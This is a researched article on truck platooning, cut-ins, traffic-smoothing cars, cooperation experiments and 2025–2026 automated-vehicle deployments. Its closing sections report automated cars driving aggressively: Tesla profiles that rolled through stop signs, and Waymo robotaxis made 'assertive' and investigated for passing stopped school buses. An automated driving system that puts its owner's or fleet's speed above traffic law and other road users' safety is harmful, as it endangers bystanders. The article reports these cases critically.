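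The cars in the middle of the platoon saved about 10 percent of their fuel, the last car about 7 percent and the leader 3 to 4 percent. The last car saved less than those in the middle because it had no car behind it to reduce its drag. With 3 m gaps, the average saving was 5.5 percent for two cars and 7.5 percent for three, and Michaelian and Browand extrapolated 8.5 percent for four. For minivans, whose blunt rears leave a stronger wake, calculations from wind-tunnel measurements gave savings about a third higher.

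Trucks saved more fuel on test tracks, where SARTRE's lead truck saved up to 7 percent and its follower up to 16 percent. Transport Canada's *Fuel Economy Testing of a Three-Vehicle Truck Platooning System* found savings 0.5 to 2 percentage points higher with streamlined trailers than with standard ones, and 1.6 points higher with empty trailers than with loaded ones. Savings did not differ significantly between 89 and 105 km/h.

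On public roads the savings were much smaller:

| Test | Gap | Leader | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buicks on separated lanes | 3–6 m | 3–4% | about 10% inside the platoon, 7% for the last car |
| SARTRE trucks on a track | 5–25 m | up to 7% | up to 16% |
| EDDI, German motorway | about 15 m | 1.3% | 3–4% |
| HelmUK, British motorways | 19 m | 0.5% on average for all three trucks, compared with ACC | (included in the average) |
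| Dutch trial | 22–33 m | not applicable, as the leader used ACC | no clear saving |

EDDI's published fuel saving of 3 to 4 percent is for the following truck alone. The two trucks together saved roughly 2.4 percent. The savings ranges Chen and Hall give for trucks are close to the track results and several times what EDDI measured.

### Why the savings shrink in traffic

Much of the difference between the fuel savings measured on tracks and on roads comes from the baseline. Track tests compare a platoon with a truck driving alone in still air, but trucks on a motorway are rarely alone and already save some fuel by following other traffic. McAuliffe and colleagues call this "background platooning". In an earlier track test, a single truck saved 1.5 to 2.6 percent by following an ordinary SUV at 43 to 87 m.

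In *Real-world impacts of truck driving with Adaptive Cruise Control on fuel consumption*, van Kempen, de Ruiter and colleagues (2021) measured the fuel use of nine Dutch trucks in normal service over six months and more than 325,000 km, correcting for changes in weight and speed. Ordinary adaptive cruise control cut fuel use by about 4.3 percent at 50 m behind another vehicle and 5.6 percent at 33 m, so driving 17 m closer saved only 1.3 percentage points more. They also cite a track study by Veldhuizen and colleagues, in which a following truck saved 9 percent at 50 m and not significantly more at 40, 30 or 20 m.

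If most of the fuel saving is available at a 50 m gap, a company that already uses ACC gains little from adding radio communication between trucks. A truck whose driver tailgates without any system may even use more fuel after switching to a platoon with a longer, safer gap. Van Kempen and colleagues write that this is why ENSEMBLE expected a following truck to save 4 to 10 percent in a track test at a 1.5-second gap, but a negligible amount in real traffic.

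Interruptions also reduce fuel savings. National Highways estimates that HelmUK's trucks would have saved 4.1 percent of their fuel if they had platooned without interruption. They platooned for only 53.5 percent of their driving time, so a proportional saving would have been about 2.2 percent. The measured saving was 0.5 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Re-forming the platoon probably accounts for most of the 1.7-point difference, since a truck that has dropped back has to accelerate to catch up. Junctions on this route were 5.6 km apart on average, so the trucks often had only about four minutes of close following before they had to separate. On the stretches where they platooned for 86 percent of the time, the measured saving was 1.8 percent, or 2.6 percent after correcting for traffic and weather.

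Small changes of speed also reduce the fuel savings. Transport Canada's *Influences on energy savings of heavy trucks using cooperative adaptive cruise control* reports that varying the speed between 89 and 105 km/h every 100 seconds cut the savings by 1 to 2 percentage points. The Dutch trucks lost even more because of their own controller. When the rear truck accelerated to correct its gap, it burned an estimated 3 litres per 100 km more, and it recovered only part of this when it slowed down. With CACC at 1 second it used 22.2 litres per 100 km, almost the same as with ACC at 1.5 seconds. Hogema and colleagues note that the engineers tuned the controller for safety and accurate gaps, not for fuel, so a gentler one could use less. But a gentler controller lets the gap vary more, and a platoon with 6 m gaps has little room for variation.

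*Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) describes 41 trips between Calgary and Edmonton, at temperatures down to −27 °C and with time gaps of 3 to 5 seconds. It reports that the follower saved an average of 5.8 percent of its fuel on flat roads but used 10.7 percent more on hilly terrain. A truck that holds a fixed time gap has to accelerate and brake when the leader does, even where its own weight would make a different speed more fuel-efficient.

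Trucks also don't drive exactly behind one another. On a track with gaps of 9 to 23 m, moving the follower half a truck's width to one side reduced its savings of roughly 10 percentage points by 3 to 4 points. Trucks that stay within their lane are usually offset by less than that, so McAuliffe and colleagues suggest a loss of 1 to 2 points.

### When another driver cuts in

A cut-in benefits one driver at the expense of the vehicles behind. In the Dutch trial, vehicles cut in ahead of the first truck an average of 69 times an hour. They cut in between the two trucks an average of 12 times an hour, or about once every 7 km. Cut-ins between the trucks ranged from about 4 an hour on the simplest stretch to 13 near Rotterdam, where ramps and weaving sections are close together.

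The rate of cut-ins did not differ significantly between time gaps of 1 and 2 seconds. At 80 km/h, these gaps are 22 and 44 m long, and a car fits into either. The trial therefore can't show whether drivers would stay out of a 6 m gap, although they would have little room to enter one. The trucks' low speed may also have raised the number of cut-ins ahead of the leader, because almost everyone was overtaking them.

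In one cut-in reported by Hogema and colleagues, the rear truck was following at 80 km/h with a time gap of 1 second when a car moved in and cut the gap to 0.55 seconds. The truck's radar measured a much shorter distance than the truck had calculated from the leader's radioed position. The controller detected the cut-in from this mismatch, switched from CACC to ACC and began to open the gap to 1.5 seconds. The car left after 7 seconds, but ACC continued to widen the gap until the driver pressed a button to restore CACC.

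These cut-ins were mild. Time-to-collision never fell below about 9 seconds, while researchers often count anything under 3.5 seconds as a conflict. On average, the rear truck slowed at only 0.15 m/s², less than it would with the throttle released. The logbooks do include one critical cut-in from the right and one case of hard manual braking for traffic ahead. The drivers also often overrode the system to let others merge, which partly explains the good result.

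Most of the cost of a cut-in is fuel. Suppose a 24-tonne truck at 80 km/h drops back 21 m to restore its gap and later closes up again. The delay costs less than half a cent, as in the earlier example of car B. If the truck brakes to slow by 3 km/h and then regains its speed, it burns about 0.03 litres of extra diesel, worth about 5 cents. A follower that saves 3.5 percent of its fuel takes about 4 km to save that much, so a cut-in every 7 km would cancel more than half of the saving. The true loss should be lower, because releasing the throttle early wastes less energy than braking.

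Measurements differ on how much cut-ins affect fuel use. In Transport Canada's track tests with three trucks at a 1.2-second time gap, periodic cut-ins did not appreciably change fuel savings. In Alberta, cut-ins and cut-outs raised the follower's fuel use by an average of 20.6 percent. The vehicles cutting in on the track followed a script, while drivers in Alberta could stay as long as they liked in gaps of 80 m or more. The Alberta figure probably covers the minutes around each event rather than whole trips, since a loss that large over a whole trip would have outweighed the saving on flat roads.

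Longer platoons provoke more cut-ins near ramps. ENSEMBLE (2022) warns that drivers entering a highway at low speed will merge into a long platoon, such as one of seven trucks, and advises against long platoons near entries. HelmUK avoided the problem by breaking up its platoons, which protected merging drivers but removed most of the fuel saving. National Highways also wants future systems to reliably detect motorcycles that cut in, and considers conflicts with merging vehicles the main remaining risk of short gaps.

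### A few cars that calm the rest

Cars that keep a longer gap can help traffic. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*. They had more than 20 cars drive around a single-lane ring about 260 m long. Although nothing blocked the road, the human drivers' small corrections grew into waves in which cars repeatedly stopped and started. The researchers then switched one car to automatic speed control. It drove at close to the average speed of the traffic and let the gap ahead of it grow and shrink, so it no longer had to brake each time the wave arrived. The waves faded, and the cars' total fuel use fell by up to 40 percent.

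The automated car gave up very little, because it would have had to stop for the wave anyway. The ring therefore isn't a social dilemma like the bottleneck that Wang, He and Li studied. It also has only one lane, so drivers can't give in to the main temptation on a highway, which is to move into the space left open by a car that holds back.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a group of American universities and partners, tried a similar approach on Interstate 24 near Nashville. It put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour, where human drivers could change lanes around them. Each car's driver steered while the software chose the speed. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained in simulation. Its reward took into account the fuel burned by the human-driven cars behind it, so that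 it would not save fuel at their expense. The policy also had to keep the gap to the car ahead above a minimum and below a maximum, since other cars tend to cut into long gaps.

Cameras above the highway recorded the traffic. The vehicles closest behind the automated cars used the least fuel, and the researchers estimate savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ring test because the researchers calculated fuel use from video instead of measuring it, and because highway traffic varies from day to day, which makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. Still, the effect was in the same direction in both tests, and the highway test included lane changes, which could have undone it.

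### Strangers, dense traffic and emergencies

All the trucks in these trials belonged to teams that wanted the platoon to work. EDDI's drivers had the same employer. ENSEMBLE showed that trucks of different brands can follow one another, but its seven makers had agreed on a specification years before they drove together. In the Dutch trial, both drivers and an operator talked by radio throughout and warned each other of approaching traffic. Nobody had to decide whether to give up time for a competitor, and nobody could gain by leaving early. The trials therefore can't show whether a vehicle like car B would open a gap for an unrelated vehicle.

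The platoons also changed lanes very little. HelmUK's trucks platooned in only one lane, and the Dutch drivers had instructions to platoon only in the rightmost lane, in daylight and good weather, and away from roadworks. The 1997 Buicks changed lanes one at a time, with an empty lane beside them. None of these tests had two platoons and a stream of human drivers competing for the same space, the situation in which the simulated trucks of Du and colleagues began to fail.

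Emergencies are the largest omission from these tests. Engineers can brake a platoon hard on a track, but they can't responsibly stage a crash ahead of one in public traffic. The road trials recorded a few unplanned emergencies. HelmUK's automatic emergency braking reduced the risk of a collision on a few occasions, but some of its activations could have endangered the vehicles behind. EDDI, HelmUK and the Dutch trial together covered about 60,000 km. Even if no collisions occurred over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20,000 km, which no truck operator would accept. A longer trial at these gaps still wouldn't show whether platoons are safe at 6 m.

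## Experiments and surveys with people

On an ordinary motorway, no project team will make strangers' vehicles cooperate, so much will depend on how owners set their cars, whether drivers make room for others, and whether they cut into short gaps. Researchers have studied these choices mostly with computer games, model cars and driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

### Setting a car before the trip

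De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, compared people who make a choice while driving with people who programme a car to make that choice for them. They ran five computer experiments with 1,225 volunteers in total.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans recruited online each played ten rounds of a four-player prisoner's dilemma and could not communicate. Each player sat in a simulated car that had come to a stop, and could turn the air conditioning on for comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half of them decided at each stop, and the other half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often.

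With 48 people in each group, a simple comparison is statistically significant only if the groups differ by at least 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect, but follow-up experiments with more people gave the same result.

Carne also reports, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, that players' social value orientation did not change the effect. The effect persisted when players could reprogramme the car during the game, and it appeared in an abstract game unrelated to cars. Players also adjusted their programmes in response to how others had behaved.

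De Melo and colleagues explain the result by proposing that programming makes the immediate reward less salient. Someone choosing a setting beforehand thinks less about the heat, and more about what is good for everyone, than someone sitting in a hot car. Gratch (2019), however, called the mechanism unclear in *Social Function of Emotions*, the final report on a related research grant. The team had expected the opposite result. Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested people would become more selfish when something else acted for them.

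A similar experiment with Chinese participants, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also found more cooperation when people programmed the car in advance. In another condition, the system made initial decisions that participants could change, and their final choices were more cooperative when the system's initial decisions were more cooperative. If car owners behave the same way, a manufacturer's default setting could affect how cooperatively a car drives as much as its owner's values do.

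These results help predict which setting an owner would choose first, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the owner would keep it. Leaving the air conditioning off slightly reduces comfort, while yielding takes time and lets another car in ahead. If a considerate setting made a car yield 40 times on a commute, at 0.9 seconds each time, the owner would lose only 36 seconds but would see 40 cars pull in. Some players adjusted their programmes to other people's behaviour, which suggests that some owners would then choose a more selfish setting. De Melo and colleagues point out that governments and manufacturers may share the decision with owners. Some cars already have driving-style settings, but the manufacturer decides what each one does.

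### When the car prevents the crash

Automation can also make people less cooperative. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. Each pair played ten rounds, driving towards each other from opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each player earned up to $1.50 per round for reaching the other end quickly, and nothing after 30 seconds. A car that left the road to let the other pass slowed down by 75 percent.

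Pairs of players faced a game of chicken, in which a pair does best by taking turns giving way. Some cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle but left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had autosteering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment. Both players in a pair always had the same equipment and knew this.

Without assistance, one car gave way to the other in 34.6 percent of rounds. With autobraking the figure rose to 48.6 percent, and with autosteering it fell to 4.7 percent. Autosteering also reduced collisions, as intended. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which players were taking turns:

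| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The drop in turn-taking under autosteering is much too large for a few pairs to explain. But each condition had only 15 pairs, so a few who settled into a regular pattern could account for most of the turn-taking in any one condition. In an additional experiment, some pairs drove five rounds with autosteering and then five without it, and the loss of reciprocity persisted after the system was turned off.

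Shirado and colleagues attribute the result to the payoffs. If an unobstructed run earns 100 points and swerving loses 40, whether the driver or the system does it, then driving straight never scores lower than swerving. It earns 100 instead of 60 if the other car swerves, and 60 either way if the other car goes straight. Two drivers who both go straight get 60 each per round, while a pair that takes turns averages 80 each. Shirado and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't quite meet the definition given earlier, since two drivers who both swerve get no more than two who both go straight.

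Making a standoff cheaper can also turn a merge into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier payoff table, merging was a game of chicken because a standoff cost each car 50 cents. If a safety filter reliably prevents the crash and a standoff costs only 2 cents of braking, less than the 3 cents for making room alone, each car does better by not making room, whatever the other does. If the filter's intervention costs 10 cents, a car still does better by making room when the other won't. Shirado and colleagues' cars with both systems resembled this second case. They stopped, slowed down and only then swerved, which cost more than making room voluntarily. Without messages, their drivers made room about as often as those with autobraking alone.

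Filters like this are necessary, but designers should expect people to learn to take advantage of them. Human drivers who know that an automated car will always brake for them have little reason to wait for a gap.

The two experiments are compatible. Players in de Melo and colleagues' experiment still bore the consequences of the choice they programmed, whereas autosteering removed the worst consequence of a selfish choice but still left drivers tempted to make one.

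### How selfish a merging car should be

In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when people meet automated cars with different settings. A human-driven car and an automated car started side by side at about 15 m/s, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended after 100 or 200 m, which gave them about 7 or 13 seconds at that speed.

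The automated car looked 6 seconds ahead and chose the pair of plans, one for itself and one for the human, that maximised

α × own reward + (1 − α) × human's reward

The computer-driven car then carried out the first step of its plan and recalculated. The selfishness factor α took six values from 0 to 1. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a social value orientation of about 34°. The 21 participants steered with a keyboard while viewing the road from above, and nobody told them that a computer drove the other car.

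The human drivers merged fastest when α was 0.6, significantly faster than with a fully selfish car. Bansal and colleagues plot the merging times without listing them in seconds. The automated car also merged at least as quickly at 0.4 and 0.6 as at 1. They do list how often each car failed to reach its lane:

| Selfishness α | Human driver failed | Automated car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
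| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

The 325 recorded trials average about 54 per setting, so the difference between 4.3 and 8.3 percent is about two failed merges and could easily be due to chance. The test of merging times is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the best setting with the selfish one and treats repeated trials by the same person as independent.

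The completely unselfish car failed because its only goal was for the human to reach the right lane. It had no reason to prefer one lane for itself, so it drifted back and forth, and participants couldn't tell what it was trying to do. To make room for others predictably, a car needs to give some weight to its own trip.

It is less clear why the fully selfish car did worse than the one at 0.6. The factor α changes both the car's objective and its prediction of the human's behaviour. Bansal and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that, at α = 1, the car plans as if the human were also trying to maximise the car's reward, and has to revise its plan when the human doesn't. A selfish car with a realistic model of human drivers might therefore have merged faster, so the experiment does not show that consideration alone caused the improvement.

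### A truck that opens or closes its gap

A platoon of trucks needs to distinguish between a driver who cuts in to save a few seconds and one who has no other choice. In *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*, Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues designed a controller to do this and tested it in a driving simulator. Four trucks drove at about 30 m/s with gaps of 9 m, and a person overtook them in a car steered by keyboard.

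The truck just behind the human driver's car models the encounter as a game. It calculates the next half second in detail and the following 5 seconds roughly, assuming that the driver usually, but not always, picks the better option. In one scenario, a car came towards the driver on the wrong side of the road, with 5 seconds' warning. The truck braked early and opened a wide gap. A version that looked only half a second ahead began to brake when the driver was already moving over, and in one run it almost hit the driver's car.

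In the other scenario, the car was approaching an exit. The truck closed its gap slightly to discourage a cut-in and save fuel, and opened it if the driver moved in anyway. This suits a driver who is only passing, but 5 seconds before the exit, a driver at 30 m/s has 150 m left beside a platoon about 106 m long and may miss the exit unless the truck makes room. The truck's model of the driver accounts for the danger of an oncoming car but not for the driver's intention to leave the highway, so the truck treats a mandatory lane change as a discretionary one.

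Stefansson and colleagues describe a clear example of a badly set trade-off. The truck's reward includes a large penalty if the human's car crashes into the oncoming car. Without that penalty, the truck may close the gap to block the human's car, because a wide gap makes it use more fuel and the crash would not lower its reward.

The researchers report individual runs, without a participant count or statistics. In the comparison, they recorded the driver's path with one controller and replayed it with the other, so the driver could not react to the second truck. They report similar results when they recorded with the other controller first. The runs show that looking further ahead can produce the right behaviour, but not how often real drivers would cut in.

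### Driving beside a closely spaced platoon

Drivers outside a platoon may still copy its short gaps. In *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons* (Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2014), 30 people followed a car on a simulated motorway. The surrounding traffic included platoons with 0.3-second gaps between vehicles in one condition, platoons with 1.4-second gaps in another, and no platoons in a third. Participants followed the car ahead more closely beside the 0.3-second platoons than beside the 1.4-second ones, and spent more time below the study's safety threshold of 1 second.

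Gouy, Diels and colleagues, in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, suggest that this behaviour may be conformity, in which drivers accept less distance than they prefer because the platoons seem to set a norm. Following that norm is dangerous for a driver without a radio link, who needs a gap of 30 m at 30 m/s even with a 1-second reaction time and brakes as strong as those of the car ahead. If the driver normally keeps 36 m but drops to 27 m beside a platoon, and the car ahead then brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, the driver hits it at 6 m/s, or 22 km/h.

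The effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the other, so the participants apparently went back to their own habits once the tight platoons were gone. A simulator session can't show whether someone who drives beside platoons every day would gradually adopt a shorter following distance. Because the participants' task was to follow another car, the study also can't show whether they would cut into a platoon.

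### What people say, what they do and what they would accept

Bansal and colleagues also asked participants after each trial whether the other car had been considerate and had driven safely. Apart from the erratic car at α = 0, people rated more selfish cars as less considerate, so the car at 0.2 scored best. Yet they merged fastest with the car at 0.6. Safety ratings showed no clear trend, which the researchers attributed to the view from above. A manufacturer that tuned its cars by such ratings could choose a setting that people like but merge more slowly with.

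None of these researchers asked people whether they would join a platoon, lead one or accept a slower trip to save money. A survey could offer respondents Car A's choice between the truck and the faster platoon. Following the truck saves €1.94 in fuel but takes 15 minutes longer, which is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at no more than about a third of Heinovski and colleagues' wage-based median. If most respondents chose the truck, either the wage-based estimate would be far too high or people would accept delays more readily in a survey than on the road. A trial in which drivers kept the money and lost the time could show which explanation is right.

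On many trips, the financial gain from platooning is so small that it may not determine whether drivers join. The driver in the earlier trip-cost example gained only 14 cents by joining a platoon. Unease about following a stranger's car at 5 m could easily matter more than that, and so could the relief of not having to watch the traffic. Truck companies face a similar uncertainty, since most of the benefit in Johansson and colleagues' model comes from a lighter workload for the following drivers. If those drivers find it tiring to watch the back of a trailer at close range, much of that benefit disappears.

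The participants in these experiments also differ from the people who would make such choices on a highway. Shirado and colleagues recruited theirs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Bansal and colleagues had 21 participants, of whom 17 were men and 20 were between 21 and 40, and analysed only the 19 with a valid driving licence. Samples like these can show that a setting or a safety system changes behaviour, but they are a poor basis for estimating what share of drivers would yield, tailgate or join a platoon, particularly among older drivers and the professional truck drivers who are likely to use platoons first.

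## Automated vehicles in regular service on highways

In late 2026, automated trucks haul paid freight on highways in the southern United States, but they don't travel in platoons. Most remaining platoons are publicly funded trials. Automated cars don't platoon either, but some change lanes by themselves, and their makers have had to decide how assertively they should do so.

### Driverless trucks that drive alone

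SAE International, an engineering society, grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the system controls either speed or steering. At Level 2 it controls both while a person supervises, and at Level 4 it needs no person on the routes it was built for. A truck that uses cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) while its driver steers is therefore at Level 1, while the new freight services aim for Level 4.

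Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, as Arminas (2025) reports in *Platooning with Ease on the I-70*. In February 2026 Aurora (2026) announced a network of ten driverless routes and forecast more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. It also planned to run its next trucks without a "ride observer", the employee who had been riding in the cab. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports that the carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks.

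Its competitors are less far along. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) describes Kodiak's plan to remove the observer from its trucks on that 219-mile route by the end of 2026. Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company had not yet made its driverless highway debut. Kodiak does run trucks with nobody on board in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, where an energy company owns 35 trucks equipped with Kodiak's system. Waabi, a Canadian developer, and Volvo began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in October 2026 with an observer in the driver's seat, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026).

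None of the three offers platooning. Volvo once developed it, and its American truck business dropped the project.

### Why truck makers gave up on platoons

Daimler gave the most explicit reasons. In January 2019, Daimler Trucks (2019) announced that platooning saved less fuel than expected even in perfect conditions, and that trucks lost part of the savings when they had to accelerate to reconnect. It saw "no business case" for platooning in long-distance transport in the United States. It also promised €500 million for Level 4 trucks, which could run almost around the clock.

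In *Daimler to pull plug on truck platooning* (Shiers, 2019), Martin Daum, then head of Daimler's truck business, put the fuel saving at 4 percent for trucks 15 m apart in perfect conditions. Because of hills and traffic, such conditions held only 20 percent of the time, so the real saving was closer to 1 percent. The trials had cost about €50 million. Daum had expected the second driver to be bored, but this never became a problem, and the safety systems worked every time a car forced its way between the trucks.

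The decision makes sense when platooning is compared with driverless trucks. If a truck gets 7 miles per gallon and diesel costs $4 a gallon, fuel costs 57 cents a mile. Saving 1 percent of that is worth 0.6 cents a mile, and saving 4 percent is worth 2.3 cents. If a driver costs 80 cents a mile, a system that replaces the driver can save 35 times as much as a platoon that cuts fuel use by 4 percent. It also doesn't need a second truck going the same way at the same time.

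Peloton, a Californian start-up that sold platooning equipment for pairs of trucks, disagreed. In CCJ's *Don't count truck platooning out just yet*, its chief executive, Josh Switkes, said that large customers were seeing excellent fuel savings and that cut-ins were rare at its gaps of 40 to 60 feet (12 to 18 m). Both men had a commercial interest in the question. Peloton ceased operations in 2021, so its customers evidently did not find the savings large enough to keep it in business. In *Truck Platooning*, an evaluation published that year, the US Federal Highway Administration reported that truck makers doubted platooning was economically viable. It rated the effect of its own research on commercial development as mixed or limited.

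Peloton's design also shows how a safety requirement can conflict with sharing savings fairly. It put the truck with the better brakes behind, as Alvarez and Horowitz's calculations require, so two companies could not take turns at the front, which is the simplest way to share the savings. The company whose truck has the weaker brakes therefore always gets the smaller saving unless the other company pays it. Switkes said that drivers had never complained about this in practice, but most of Peloton's trips may have paired trucks from a single fleet, where it doesn't matter which truck saves the fuel.

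Another start-up, Locomation, tried to save drivers' hours as well as fuel. One person drove the lead truck while a second rested in an automated follower, then they swapped. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the company expected two trucks to run 20 to 22 hours a day this way, and that a consultancy estimated a 19 percent cut in operating costs. Locomation sold its technology in 2023. The idea depends on a stage in which a truck can follow another without a driver but can't drive by itself, and investors may have expected that stage to be short.

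### Platoons that still run

From April 2025, two trucks delivered ordinary freight for EASE Logistics as a platoon on Interstate 70 between Columbus, Ohio, and Indianapolis (Lockridge 2025, *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70*). The rear truck copied the leader's path, speed and braking, and slowed or stopped if another vehicle moved in between. A professional driver with about 260 hours of training sat behind the wheel of each truck, and purple lights on the cabs signalled to police that the trucks were linked.

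The equipment came from Kratos, a defence company that first built it to reduce the number of soldiers in supply convoys. EASE Logistics' *I-70 Truck Automation Corridor* states that Kratos systems also run on short routes in farming, forestry and energy, and move the crash barriers that protect road workers. In those jobs the follower can run without a driver, which saves a driver's wage.

EASE Logistics attributes the short gap to the system's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for a person. At 70 mph, a truck travels 38 to 53 m in the time saved. But the company also gives a truck's stopping distance from 70 to 75 mph as up to 180 feet, which would require a deceleration of about 9 m/s², close to the limit for a good car. The federal standard allows most new loaded tractor-trailers 250 feet to stop from 60 mph, or about 340 feet from 70 mph at the same deceleration.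 A truck's brakes therefore affect the safe gap far more than the company's comparison suggests.

Bremer and Failla report in *Driving Change*, a presentation from the first year, that the trucks could link up on only 63 percent of the 356-mile round trip. The trucks platooned for almost half of all miles, or nearly 80 percent of the eligible ones. In *Trucking moves closer to autonomy*, Roeth reports that they platooned for 40 percent of the longer run of 24,422 miles (both trucks combined).

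The fuel figures are less convincing. The trucks averaged 8.88 miles per gallon in platoon and 7.86 otherwise, so they used 11.5 percent less fuel per mile in platoon, a larger saving than in any of the European road trials. Part of the difference comes from the road, because drivers platooned on open highway when conditions allowed and drove separately on the harder stretches. Roeth puts the total saving at 319 gallons. If the trucks platooned for 40 percent of 24,422 miles, they would have saved only about 143 gallons at those averages. Saving 319 gallons would require cutting fuel use while platooning by about a quarter, far more than any test has achieved.

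An earlier Ohio project with the same company covered nearly 44,000 miles, just over 11,000 of them in platoon, according to TRC, the test centre that took part. EASE estimated a fuel saving of about 10 percent, but nobody officially measured it.

The corridor project has since moved to trucks that drive individually. In March 2026 it added three trucks with driver assistance for another carrier, as Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reports. Its newest deployment is two cabless electric trucks from the Swedish company Einride. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) describes them shuttling on private land and local roads between EASE warehouses in Marysville while a remote operator watches each one.

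In Asia, developers have pursued platoons mainly to save labour. In February 2021 Japan's government ran a platoon of three trucks on the Shin-Tomei Expressway at 80 km/h with gaps of about 9 m. In the second and third trucks, staff sat beside an empty driver's seat. In November 2025 the Chinese company Pony.ai announced trucks for platoons of five, with a person in the first truck, and expected them to cut freight costs per kilometre by 29 percent.

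| Platoon | Trucks | Who is on board | Main saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton, until 2021 | 2 | A driver steering each truck | Fuel |
| Locomation, until 2023 | 2 | One driver at work, one resting in the follower | Drivers' hours |
| Japanese expressway test, 2021 | 3 | A driver in the first, staff in the passenger seats of the others | Drivers' hours |
| Ohio and Indiana, from 2025 | 2 | A driver in each truck | Fuel |
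| Pony.ai's plan, 2025 | 5 | A person in the first truck | Drivers' hours |

Long platoons with driverless followers make merging at ramps a problem again. Five 16 m trucks with 9 m gaps take up 116 m of road, more than the ten-car platoon that a merging driver could not get past in a 250 m acceleration lane. Driverless followers also have nobody on board to notice a merging driver in trouble and let them in, as the Dutch drivers often did by overriding their system.

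### Cars with an assertive setting

Several makes of car can now change lanes without a command from the driver. General Motors' Super Cruise moves out to pass a slower vehicle and moves back afterwards, and Tesla has let its cars do this without the driver's confirmation since 2019. These are Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible.

In 2018 Tesla also let drivers choose how readily the car changed lanes to gain speed, with three settings: mild, average and "Mad Max". On the mild setting, the car changed lanes only if the vehicle ahead held it well below its set speed, while on the Mad Max setting a small loss of speed was enough. The setting resembles MOBIL's threshold for changing lanes rather than its politeness factor, which weighs the effect on other drivers.

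When the magazine *Consumer Reports* tested the automatic lane changes in 2019, it found that the car cut in front of faster vehicles without leaving enough space behind it in the new lane, and did worse than a competent human driver.

A later set of profiles covered the whole driving style. Tesla told owners that under the 2021 "Assertive" profile the car would follow more closely, change lanes more often, stay in the passing lane and sometimes roll through stop signs. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove the rolling stops, after the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) objected. The recall did not change the other three behaviors, since following closely and changing lanes often are not in themselves illegal.

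In October 2025 Tesla revived the name Mad Max for a driving profile that goes faster and changes lanes more often than its "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information and that the person behind the wheel was responsible for obeying traffic law. The same month, the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

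Over 30 km, an owner saves roughly 39 seconds by driving at 120 km/h instead of 115. If one of the car's lane changes delays the car behind and the 20 cars following it by 0.9 seconds each, as in the earlier example of car B, they lose about 19 seconds in total. Two such lane changes therefore delay the others by about as much as the owner saves on the whole trip. On an empty road the same setting delays nobody, so a fixed profile is too crude to suit both conditions, as a fixed lane-change penalty was in the simulations.

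### Robotaxis that stopped being polite

A robotaxi operator sets the driving style of its whole fleet, and passengers have no say in it. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the cars of Waymo, the largest American operator, had become noticeably more aggressive in San Francisco, changing lanes faster and no longer letting everyone go first. A Waymo manager said the company had made the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupted traffic, and that it could not otherwise have expanded in a busy city.

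This is the real case closest to the conflict between speed and cooperation, and the company's argument has some support in the research. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter lane-change rule for much the same reason, and a car that gives way too readily delays the cars queuing behind it.

Critics answer that "assertive" driving can become illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. That October, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in December. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding, but Waymo declined.

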